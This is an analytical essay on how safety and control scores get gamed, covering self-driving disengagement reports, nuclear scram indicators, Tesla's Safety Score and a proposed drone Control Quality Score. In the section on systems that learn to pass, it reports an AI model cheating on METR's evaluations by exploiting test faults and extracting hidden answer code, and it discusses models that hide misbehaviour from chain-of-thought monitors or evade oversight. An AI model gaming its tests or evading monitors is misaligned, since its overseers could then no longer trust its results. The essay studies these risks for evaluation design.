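From 2014, California required companies with permits to test self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", in which the technology failed or a safety driver had to take over for safety. Companies had reason to keep the count low, because fewer disengagements looked like progress. But a company that tests on quiet roads will usually have fewer than one that tests downtown, and each company had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A safety driver who knows that every takeover counts against the company may also wait a little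 longer before taking the wheel.

Developers also complained in early 2020 that the reports were an irrelevant and inaccurate way to measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), which relays a Reuters story. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has said the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They also exclude driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

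All this makes disengagements a poor measure and gives companies an incentive to keep them low, but it doesn't prove that any company manipulated its figures. In its announcements, the DMV doesn't accuse any company of doing so.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April that end the disengagement reports. Some provisions take effect in stages. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, including miles driven, system failures, hard braking and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

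The new measures leave less to the company's judgement. Hard braking, for example, means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Measuring it still gives developers a reason to make cars brake more gently. Gentler braking would be an improvement where hard braking is needless, since 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But it would be dangerous if a child ran into the road.

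### Operators who avoid a bad reading

Sahoo's freshness indicator returns to 1 when the commander confirms a drone's briefing, whether or not the commander has read it. Suppose all eight drones send briefings at minute 15 and each takes a minute to read. A careful commander reaches the eighth drone's briefing at minute 22 and confirms it at minute 23. With the tolerated time of 53 minutes inferred from the river scenario, that drone's indicator has by then fallen to

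1 − 23 ÷ 53 = 0.57.

If the score follows the drone that has waited longest, the swarm loses its permissions while the commander is reading the briefings. A commander who clicks through all eight in 24 seconds keeps the indicator at or above 0.71, and so scores higher despite knowing less about the drones.

Sahoo's mandatory reviews create a second incentive. Commanders can be held accountable for a score below 0.6, so they have a personal reason to agree with the drones. At minute 28 of the river scenario, the score was 0.58. If the commander had stated a confidence in the target three percentage points closer to the drones', the score would have been 0.61, and there would have been no restriction or review.

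Nobody has observed either behaviour, but the nuclear industry has argued over a similar problem for decades. A "scram" is an emergency shutdown of a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses several indicators to help decide how closely to supervise a plant, and one of them is

unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was running.

Since 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year, a plant with one scram in a typical year scores about 1, and a second scram doubles the score. The indicator counts manual shutdowns as well as automatic ones, so an operator who sees trouble coming might hesitate to shut down the reactor. NRC correspondence records an earlier warning from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, that emphasis on such counts could lead to unsafe practices.

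In March 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of its performance indicators. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that several commissioners had doubts. Chairman Meserve noted that plant owners and others had discussed the issue at length while developing the indicators and had not seen a meaningful disincentive to manual scrams. Commissioner Merrifield had asked many plant managers about it, and none had raised that concern. Both still wanted the staff to look into it.

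The NRC then tested a replacement definition for six months, and the 13 participating plants recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions (NRC, 2002). But when the staff reviewed all 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but nobody found a workable one for the other seven. The replacement also didn't resolve the concern about hesitant operators, so the NRC kept the original. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a Nuclear Energy Institute paper (Riti, 2026), confirms that the NRC still counts both manual and automatic scrams.

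These documents contain no known case of an operator delaying a shutdown to protect the count, so this kind of gaming is only suspected. But a few seconds of hesitation would be hard to prove afterwards, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Drivers and a perfect score

Tesla drivers provide better evidence. In 2021, Tesla began grading customers' driving with a Safety Score to decide who would get the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance system. Vice noted that the company was unusually open about how it calculated the score. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that people with a score of 100 would probably get access first. Drivers therefore knew the formula and had an incentive to raise their scores.

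In a post that Teslarati reproduced, one driver wrote that she had lost points for braking hard at two lights that turned yellow but none for speeding up at another, which felt more dangerous. A writer in CleanTechnica's *How to Get a Tesla Safety Score of 100* (2021) described slowing down well before a green light and then, past a certain point, speeding up so that he would not need to brake if it changed. He considered this legal and safe. An owners' forum post, *guide to a perfect safety score for the fsd beta queue*, recommended letting Autopilot handle sudden braking because its braking did not count.

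The score used hard braking as a share of all braking, so drivers could also lower that share by adding gentle braking. In another forum thread, *the unsafe braking score I receive for actually stopping for yellow lights*, an owner suggested going for an extra drive after a hard stop. If 6 of the day's 120 seconds of braking are hard, the share is 5%. Another 120 seconds of gentle braking cuts it to 2.5%, although the amount of hard braking is unchanged.

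These accounts show that some drivers changed their behaviour, or recommended doing so, to improve the score. They don't show how many did, or whether roads became more dangerous. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) repeats an unproven, second-hand story about someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking, but its writer thought the score had made people drive more safely overall. Gaming the score is compatible with safer driving overall, because a driver may keep a better distance all day and still speed up at a yellow light.

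Tesla later stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. If the car fails to detect the light, the driver still loses points. The current formula, in Tesla's *Safety Score*, has a different weakness:

score = share of miles with Full Self-Driving on × 100 + share of miles with it off × ordinary score.

When a driving score gives 100 for every mile driven with the automated system, drivers can raise their scores by driving less themselves. Someone who scores 70 on their own driving and uses the system for 60% of their miles gets 88. The miles driven with the system may be safer, but the formula assumes that they are. A human control score with a similar rule would reward operators for handing more work to the machine.

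### When the scorekeeper has a stake

The people who calculate a score can change it more directly than the people it measures can. Doing Business was a World Bank index that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2020 the bank found irregularities in the data for four countries in the 2018 and 2020 editions. With corrected data, China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank hired to investigate, attributed the changes in China's data to pressure from the bank's leadership. The bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her role. The bank ended the index in September 2021.

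This is a proven case of altered data, though people disagree about who was responsible. Sahoo's proposal that governments publish overall Control Quality Score statistics and use the scores to verify treaties carries the same risk. A defence ministry reporting on its own drones has at least as much reason to inflate the figures as a bank has to please a large member state.

### Adversaries who want a low score

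An enemy may want to lower the score. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance": an attacker deliberately lowers the indicators so that the software restricts the drones. The attacker can do this without damaging a drone. For example, false evidence that a good sensor is compromised might lead the commander to reset correct beliefs, and healthy drones that appear to behave strangely might be isolated from the swarm.

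A score that takes the minimum of its indicators is easier to game, because an attacker has to lower only one. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of pushing each of six indicators below 0.6, the probability of restricting the swarm is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. With twelve indicators it would be 72%. An average would be harder to push down, but it would also hide real failures.

An enemy can lower the score by actually reducing control. If jamming cuts the commander off from the drones, control is lower, and a restriction is appropriate even if the enemy wanted it. The false sensor data in the river scenario also caused a real loss of control. Denial of governance is a measurement problem only when the score falls more than control does.

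Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and including such attacks in the tests before deployment. The tests are clearly useful, but randomisation helps less than it seems to. Suppose the software draws the limit for restricted autonomy at random from between 0.55 and 0.65. An attacker who can push the score down to 0.60 now succeeds half the time, but one who can push it to 0.50 always succeeds. Randomisation would also let the swarm at minute 28, which scored 0.58, keep its permissions in 30% of cases, although one of its drones is mostly ignoring an order.

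Drawing a new random limit every minute to hinder attackers would cause a different problem. A swarm with a steady score of 0.62, which the fixed limit of 0.6 would not restrict, would have a 30% chance of restriction each minute and a 97% chance of at least one restriction in ten minutes.

Secret limits may protect against an enemy who knows the formula but has never watched the drones operate. However, they make accountability much harder. A commander who doesn't know the limit can't predict when the drones will lose permissions, and so is less able to direct them. Investigators can't judge whether a restriction came too late unless they know which limit applied. Secrecy also conflicts with Sahoo's wish for scores that other countries can check. If a ministry announces that its drones spent 98% of their time above the limit, the figure means little to anyone who doesn't know the limit.

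A compromise would be to publish the formulas and the approved range, tell the commander the limit before each mission, and record it in a log that nobody can alter. Outside inspectors could then check old missions without revealing the current setting. Hiding which commands are probes is less of a problem than hiding the limits, because reviewers can see the full list after the mission.

It may be more effective to make a successful attack less valuable. Surveillance drones limited to reversible actions can still watch the river, so an enemy gains little by restricting them. The enemy gains more by restricting armed drones, because the restriction stops their strikes. A commander would have to accept this, because the alternative is to let armed drones continue when there is evidence that they may be out of control.

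### Systems that learn to pass

AI agents can also satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect score. The paper expected no deliberate manipulation because the models it studied were not capable enough, but it warned that this might change.

By June 2026 it had changed, at least for software tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The model exploited faults in some tests or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the tasks as intended. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it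 had tested with the same basic agent software. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in all three rows. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

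The cheating is well documented, but its cause is less clear. METR says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation also measured ability to do software tasks, not willingness to accept corrections. Still, designers of a control score would also have to decide how to count cheating. If an agent passes a correction test by exploiting a fault in the test, the software could count the result as compliance, discard it or treat it as a failure. Treating it as a failure works only if someone detects the cheating, but it is the only option that makes sense for a score used to grant permissions, because cheating on a control test is evidence against the agent.

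Training a system on a measure makes gaming harder to detect. METR supports OpenAI's decision not to train models against their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before they answer. If developers penalised signs of misbehaviour there, a model might learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning and still misbehave. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, and says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer of them. Similarly, a drone that scores 0.99 after training on the control score may have become more controllable or only better at the test.

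### Which remedies work

Audits work best when the auditor collects new evidence. If a vendor submits the highest-scoring of ten versions, retesting it removes the luck from its score, whereas checking the vendor's paperwork would not. To check whether commanders read their briefings, an auditor could ask a factual question about a briefing immediately after they confirm it. An eight-hour mission with eight drones and a checkpoint every 15 minutes requires 256 confirmations. If a commander leaves a fifth of the briefings unread, ten questions at random moments have an 89% chance of covering at least one unread briefing. The commander might still guess the right answer, and each question takes a little of the commander's time.

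An evaluator's independence matters as much as its method. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. California's new rules partly avoid this problem by letting police officers issue notices when a self-driving car breaks traffic law, which gives the DMV evidence that doesn't come from the companies. The NRC is reducing its own checks. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC cites better performance across the industry, but less inspection gives it fewer chances to notice problems that the indicators miss.

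Rotation makes it harder to prepare for a particular measure. Suppose a developer has trained a drone to obey 20 known test orders every time, while it obeys only 70% of others. A fixed test of those 20 orders gives a score of 1. If the certifier instead draws 20 orders at random from a bank of 200, which includes the original 20, the expected score is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73.

This is also the drone's true rate across the bank. If the bank covers the orders commanders give, a developer that trains the drone for all 200 orders has probably made it more obedient in general, which is what the test is for.

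Rotating the indicators themselves has a bigger drawback, because nobody can then compare this year's score with last year's. California has now broken a series that began in 2014, and it will take years to learn how useful the new measures are. Running the old and new versions of an indicator side by side is safer. The NRC did this in its pilot and discovered the missing scrams before it had given up the old version. The designer of a control score could keep a few indicators permanently and rotate the test orders and probes used to measure them.

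Keeping the score out of training removes the most direct pressure on an AI system. Developers will still need some measure of whether their changes improve control. They could train on one set of correction tests and leave a second set with an outside body. If a drone scores 0.95 on the first and 0.70 on the second, it has probably learned the first set of tests. The second set slowly loses its value too, because a developer that submits versions until one passes is selecting on it, and part of the final score will again be luck.

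A control score must have consequences, because its purpose is to restrict drones. But it doesn't have to determine anyone's bonus, promotion or place in a queue, as the Safety Score did. Sahoo's review is harder to separate from the score, since someone has to investigate serious failures. Reviewing a random sample of high-scoring missions as well would partly solve this. Being reviewed would then be a weaker sign of poor performance, and investigators might find the commanders who clicked through every briefing.

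## Testing whether a score measures control

A control score can be wrong in several ways even if nobody games it, and each needs a separate test. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same situation agree, for example when two evaluators rate the same mission. Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is named after, here human control rather than the operator's mood or the ease of the mission. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether the drones will obey the next serious order. Robustness is how little the result changes when the designer makes other defensible choices about weights, limits or the aggregation rule.

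A score can be perfectly reliable and robust without measuring anything. A program that displayed 0.8 for every mission would be both. Getting the same score from the same log is not evidence of reliability, because software does that anyway. Reliability is in doubt for the inputs that somebody has to judge, such as how far a drone's interpretation of an order departs from its intended meaning, or how irreversible an action is.

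### Felt control in a driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measurements of driving behaviour match drivers' own sense of control. At Delft University of Technology, 24 drivers wearing virtual reality headsets steered a simulated car along a country road while the car kept itself at 50 km/h. They had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic while an automated system also steered.

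Each driver completed one trial without automation and eight with it, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both continuously apply force to the steering wheel, and each can sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to switch it off, and it takes over again after the driver lets go. Every automated trial contained a silent failure, in which the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not steered away.

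The simulator recorded data including how quickly drivers reacted to the failure, how hard they steered, how close they came to the motorcyclist and how often they took over. It also recorded conflict, meaning how strongly the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of these statements, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", came from the properties of meaningful human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

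George and colleagues had written down 15 predictions about how the behaviour would relate to these five ratings:

| Rating | Predictions | Confirmed | Significant in the opposite direction | No clear relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The car understood me | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I understood the car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| We worked together | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
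| I felt responsible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **1** | **1** | **13** |

The confirmed prediction was that drivers would feel less understood when there was more steering conflict (slope −0.34). The reversed prediction was that drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure would feel less in control, but they felt more in control (slope 0.24).

The reversed result may be a coincidence. If none of the 15 relations existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% limit. A common correction divides that limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. The result for conflict (p = 0.001) passes this stricter limit, but the result for reaction time (p = 0.014) does not. The 13 unclear results are weak evidence too, because 24 drivers are too few to detect a modest relation.

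George and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal, if it is real. The first is that drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late. But with shared control, drivers reacted faster and also tended to feel more in control, which is the opposite of what complacency would produce. The second is that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, and a big correction feels more like control than a small one. In that case, the driver who came closest to hitting the motorcyclist might give the highest rating.

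The comparison between the two modes went better, with four of eight predictions holding. With shared control, drivers reacted faster, needed less force, kept a longer time to collision and took over more often. The ratings and the behaviour therefore both favoured shared control, but after the analysis controlled for mode, the ratings conflicted with the reaction times. Someone choosing between two steering systems could reasonably use such ratings, but a live score has to distinguish one moment from another, and the ratings did worst at that.

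When a predicted relation fails to appear, the behavioural measure, the rating or the theory connecting them may be wrong. Here there is good reason to suspect the rating. The automation followed a prerecorded route and did not adapt to any driver, yet drivers' ratings of how well it understood them varied with how hard the wheel pushed back. A manufacturer could raise this rating by softening the steering, without making the car any more responsive to what the driver wants.

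Felt control matters for some purposes. A driver who feels powerless may not try to intervene, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they felt unable to influence. But George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that someone has control. Felt control is the wrong standard for testing a score that determines what drones may do, because the commander who most needs a warning is the one who feels in control but isn't. A better test is whether the person managed to change the system's behavior in time.

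### Raters who agree with one another

Ratings of a system's governance have a similar problem. Nayak and colleagues scored their eleven cyber operations and the hypothetical defensive system. To check whether others would arrive at the same scores, they then gave three instances of a large language model the scoring rules and a one-line summary of each case. Each instance ran separately, without access to the paper or its scores.

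The usual statistic for such a test is the intraclass correlation, which in this version is

variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The reliability coefficient is 1 if all the differences in the ratings come from the cases, and close to 0 if they come from the raters or from chance. For the three instances, it was 0.97 overall and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 on single dimensions. It was lowest for Time, the interval in which an operator can still intervene.

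Yet the raters' scores were far from those in the paper:

| | Nayak and colleagues | Language model raters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total for a real operation | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Total for the hypothetical system | 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Threshold for a mostly civilian target | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Does the hypothetical system pass? | Yes | No |

For the real operations, the average difference was 0.20, which is large because the paper's totals for them average only 0.29. The raters also failed the one system that had passed in the paper.

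Raters can agree closely and still all be wrong, because the formula only compares them with one another. If three thermometers from the same factory all read two degrees too low, they agree perfectly. Instances of one language model have the same training and probably many of the same errors, so they are more like those thermometers than like three independent experts.

Raters had to choose the lower description when information was missing, and this rule may have produced some of their close agreement. A one-line summary leaves out a great deal, so raters who applied the rule would often have given the same low score. The rule would also explain why they scored the real operations lower. Because it lowers the scores, it favours the finding that no real operation came near the threshold, although Nayak and colleagues write that it works against this finding.

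The mix of cases also raises the intraclass correlation. Suppose the cases' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. The correlation is then 0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 0.0016) = 0.98. If the raters made the same errors on cases with a standard deviation of only 0.05, it would be 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0016) = 0.61. Eleven badly controlled weapons are easy to tell apart from one deliberately well-governed system, but a live control score often has to separate 0.58 from 0.62, and a test with such different cases gives little idea of whether it can.

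Nayak and colleagues also calculated how much error their verdicts could tolerate. The best real operation, with a total of 0.66, would reach the threshold of 0.875 if every score rose by 0.215, while the hypothetical system, with a total of 0.91, would no longer pass if every score fell by 0.035. These two figures are the distances from the threshold, because the weights add up to 1 and changing all five scores by some amount therefore changes the total by that amount.

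The raters scored the hypothetical system about 0.10 lower than the paper did, roughly three times the margin by which it passed, so its pass means very little, as Nayak and colleagues say. They think no plausible scoring error would change the verdict on the real operations. That is probably right, but the margin of 0.215 is less safe than it looks. The raters scored Volt Typhoon, the operation with the highest score in the paper, at least 0.29 lower than the paper did. An error of that size in the other direction would have exceeded the margin.

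The paper also presents three excluded incidents as evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a score distinguishes what it measures from things that merely resemble it. Two of them, the SolarWinds intrusion and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, fell outside the paper's definition of an autonomous weapon because people had directed the actions. But the definition excluded them before anyone scored them, so they provide no evidence about the score. Scoring them would have tested it, because a model that measures human control should give a much higher score to an attack that people directed step by step than to a worm that spread on its own.

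### Predicting failures

A score that forecasts failures is useful even if people disagree about what to call it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a "loss-of-control score" for AI models and tested whether it forecasts failures. A higher score means more danger. Evaluators calculate it before deployment, not while a system runs.

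The score has three factors. Misaligned motive covers tendencies such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Harm-enabling capability covers working autonomously, as well as knowledge and skills that could do serious damage. Monitoring evasion covers abilities such as deception and sabotage of oversight. The three factors comprise 13 aspects, which 29 sets of tests measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers average the aspects within each factor and then multiply:

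loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

They multiplied the three factors because they consider each one necessary for a loss of control. Each factor is a fraction, so the scores are small, ranging from 0.06 to 0.17.

To test the score, Huang and colleagues put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in closed environments, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out a specified harmful action and a second AI model monitoring it failed to notice. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising straight-line relation, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) The researchers also calculated a separate score for each scenario from the three aspects most relevant to it. Across all model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57, and within the four groups of scenarios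 it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

Thirteen is a small number for a correlation. The standard method transforms r so that its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3):

½ × ln((1 + 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84)) = 1.22
1.22 ± 1.96 ÷ √10 = 0.60 to 1.84.

Transformed back to the correlation scale, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Squaring these limits implies that the score accounts for between 29% and 90% of the variation in failure rates. The interval assumes that the models are independent, but five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two come from DeepSeek. With one independent observation for each of the eight developers and the same correlation, the interval would widen to 0.33 to 0.97. The score is almost certainly related to the failures in this test, but nobody can say yet how closely.

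The same 13 models appear in every scenario, so the 260 pairs of models and scenarios are not independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 0.48 to 0.65 around the correlation of 0.57, which is too narrow. A correlation of 0.57 means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Some of the rest is due to chance, which no score could predict. With only 20 cases, a model whose true failure rate in a scenario is 30% will often fail in 20% or 40% of them.

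The correlation is weaker evidence because the score and the outcome overlap. Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one aspect from each factor. They measured one of those aspects, sabotage, by having a model complete a risky task and checking whether it evaded a monitor. This is very close to their definition of a failure, so part of the correlation may show only that two similar tests give similar results. The researchers point out that they can't wait for a real loss of control to test the score, so they need some kind of simulation. A later test with scenarios designed by other people would be more convincing.

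Huang and colleagues also don't compare the combined score with its separate factors in the main text or methods. When factors are multiplied, the one that varies most in proportion to its size has the most influence on the result. They report that the models differed most on monitoring evasion, so this factor alone might have predicted failures about as well as the combined score. They do show that capability doesn't fully explain the failures, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities.

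Even a perfect correlation between control scores and failures wouldn't justify a response band. If a designer subtracted 0.3 from every score, the correlation would stay the same, but many drones would lose their permissions. To set a limit at 0.6, a designer has to know how often control fails at scores of 0.55 and 0.65. None of the studies here provides these failure rates for a live score.

### Changing the design on purpose

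The limit of 0.6 also has no fixed meaning if another reasonable design would have produced a different score from the same readings. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed a way to test this and applied it to the United Nations' technology achievement index. In an uncertainty analysis, the designer lists plausible options for each doubtful choice and recalculates the index for many combinations of them. The spread of the results shows how much the index depends on its design. The designer then uses a sensitivity analysis to find which choices cause the spread.

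Minute 28 of Sahoo's river scenario is a small example, with three doubtful choices that each have two options. The software can take the minimum of the six indicators or their arithmetic mean. The target for corrections can be 0.6 or 1. The largest tolerated gap between the commander's confidence and the drones' can be 1 or 0.6. This makes eight versions of the score:

| Correction target | Largest tolerated gap | Minimum | Arithmetic mean |
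|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 Restricted | 0.78 Elevated |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 Restricted | 0.73 Elevated |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 Minimal | 0.73 Elevated |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 Minimal | 0.69 Elevated |

The same drones at the same moment score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.78, but a commander who sees 0.58 on the screen has no way of knowing this.

To find the share of the spread that one choice accounts for, the designer averages the scores for each of its options and calculates

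variance of these averages ÷ variance of all the scores.

Scores average 0.395 across the four versions that use the minimum and 0.733 across the four that use the mean. The variance of these two averages is 0.0285, and the variance of all eight scores is 0.0355, so the aggregation rule accounts for 80% of the variance. The tolerated gap accounts for 10% and the correction target for 3%. The remaining 7% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For instance, with the minimum and a strict limit on the gap, epistemic alignment sets the score at 0.30 whichever correction target is used.

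A designer with little time should therefore settle the aggregation rule first. But the percentages depend on which options the designer includes. A designer who compared only the arithmetic and geometric means would conclude that the rule hardly matters. Paruolo and colleagues call this kind of analysis "invasive" because the analyst has to spell out every source of uncertainty. Their own measure of an indicator's influence requires only the finished index and its indicators, but it can't show what another design would have produced.

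Published indices usually report such tests in terms of ranks. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025), for example, uses the average number of places that areas move when the design changes. Rank measures can hide changes of tier. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI and sorts them into tiers. With equal weights, only one jurisdiction changed tier. An extreme weighting gave two of the six categories 30% each and the others 10% each. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the original, but ten jurisdictions changed tier. The response bands of a control score work like tiers, so a designer should report how often the band changes, not how little the ranking changes.

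Cases in the middle of a ranking tend to be the least stable when a score's design changes. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found that its weights, structure and aggregation method all affected the results, particularly for some countries in the middle of the ranking. In a control score, the cases near the limits matter most, because a small change in design there can restrict a swarm or release it.

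### A trial for the Control Quality Score

Sahoo suggests calibrating the six indicators with AgentBench and ToolEmu, two existing test environments for AI agents. These could help calibrate the indicators that describe a drone's behaviour. But they test agents without a commander, so they can't show whether the score measures human control. Testing that would require experienced commanders to supervise simulated drones while something goes wrong.

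In such a trial, the experimenters would seed failures, which means causing known faults at random times without telling the commander. Some missions should have no fault, and some should look alarming although the commander is in full control. In the Delft simulator, every automated trial contained a failure and the instructions warned of possible errors, so drivers probably watched more closely than they would on an ordinary road. A mixture of missions prevents this, and it also tests whether the score falls only when it should:

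| Seeded situation | What a valid score would do | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data reach only the drones | Fall | Falls, because the commander disagrees with the drones |
| The same false data reach the drones and the commander | Fall | Stays high, because everyone agrees |
| A drone acknowledges an order and mostly carries on as before | Fall | Falls, if the software measures the drone's response |
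| The commander orders five strikes and the drones carry out each correctly | Stay high | Falls, because the irreversibility budget runs down |
| Nothing goes wrong | Stay high | Stays high, if briefings are on time |

The main outcome should be recovery of control. Every mission would contain a moment when the drones have to change what they are doing, either because of the seeded fault or because of an event such as a civilian convoy entering the area. Before the trial, a panel would write down what the drones ought to be doing ten minutes after that moment. The commander would have recovered control if the drones were doing it by then. This outcome tests whether the commander can notice the problem, choose an order and get the drones to follow it.

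The software would record the score two minutes after the problem begins, and only orders after that point would count towards the outcome. Otherwise the same failed order could both lower the score and count as the failure that the score predicted, much like the overlap in Huang and colleagues' test. The software should also not restrict the drones at this stage, because if a low score led to a restriction that prevented the failure, a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

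Two raters would watch each recording and judge whether the drones reached the required state. They should be blinded to the score and the type of fault, because a rater who sees a score of 0.35 will be more likely to conclude that the commander had lost control. The raters' agreement measures their reliability. To measure their accuracy as well, the experimenters can include some recordings where the simulator's log shows whether the drones reached that state. Nayak and colleagues did not check their raters against known answers in this way.

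The score then has to predict recovery better than its best single indicator does. A convenient measure is how often the score is higher in a randomly chosen mission where the commander recovered control than in one where the commander did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. If the Control Quality Score reaches 0.80 and the correction indicator alone reaches 0.79, the other five indicators add complexity but almost no predictive power. The experimenters should choose the best indicator using half of the missions and compare it with the score in the other half, because the top indicator's lead over the other five is partly luck. They could also ask commanders, at the same moment, how much control they feel they have. If those answers predict recovery better than the score does, the score isn't ready to use.

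This comparison needs many missions. Suppose the score and the best indicator, each with a fixed limit, make different predictions in 20% of missions, and the score is right in 70% of those. The score would then be right 8 percentage points more often overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 47 missions in which the predictions differ, which means about 235 missions in total. Thirty commanders with eight missions each would provide 240, which would take 160 hours in the simulator at 40 minutes per mission. Missions with the same commander resemble one another, so the trial would need somewhat more than this.

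The response bands need a separate test. To show with 95% confidence that commanders fail to recover control in fewer than 5% of missions that score above 0.8, the trial would need 59 such missions with no failures, or 93 with one failure. The researchers should also set the correction target, the tolerated gap and the other limits before the first mission, because someone could otherwise adjust them afterwards to fit the data. They should then report how the results change under alternative limits.

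If the score passes, a second stage could test whether using it helps. The experimenters would switch on the automatic restrictions in a random half of the missions, then compare the two halves on how often control fails, how much harm results and how many missions succeed. Even if the score predicts failures well, the restrictions might make missions worse by limiting drones at bad moments.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists testing assumptions that AI agents challenge, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence is up to date. An agent may respond differently when the same situation occurs twice, so the trial should run each type of fault several times. When the developer updates the model that controls the drones, someone has to repeat at least part of the trial, because the earlier results, even if good, came from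 the previous version.

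## Profiles, vetoes and decision rules in place of one number

Even if a score passed both stages of such a trial, a commander would learn from it only that control had weakened, not where the problem was or what to do about it. Hospitals, car testers and nuclear regulators face a similar problem, and they often keep some readings separate and add rules that a plain average cannot express. These formats also have drawbacks, because a single number works well for several purposes.

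### What a single number is good for

Software that restricts drones needs a rule that turns a drone's six readings into a decision to carry on or stop, and a score with a limit is about the simplest such rule. A commander of eight drones has 48 readings, too many to check before every order. A regulator comparing how well two forces control their drones needs figures that mean the same thing in both.

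Many British hospitals used early warning scores, which turn a patient's pulse, breathing and other signs into points, but they used different ones. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff who moved between hospitals had to learn a new system, and warnings could be missed. The College, a professional body for doctors, introduced a common score in 2012 and revised it in 2017. The project's chairman wrote that developing the score was fairly easy compared with persuading people to give up their own.

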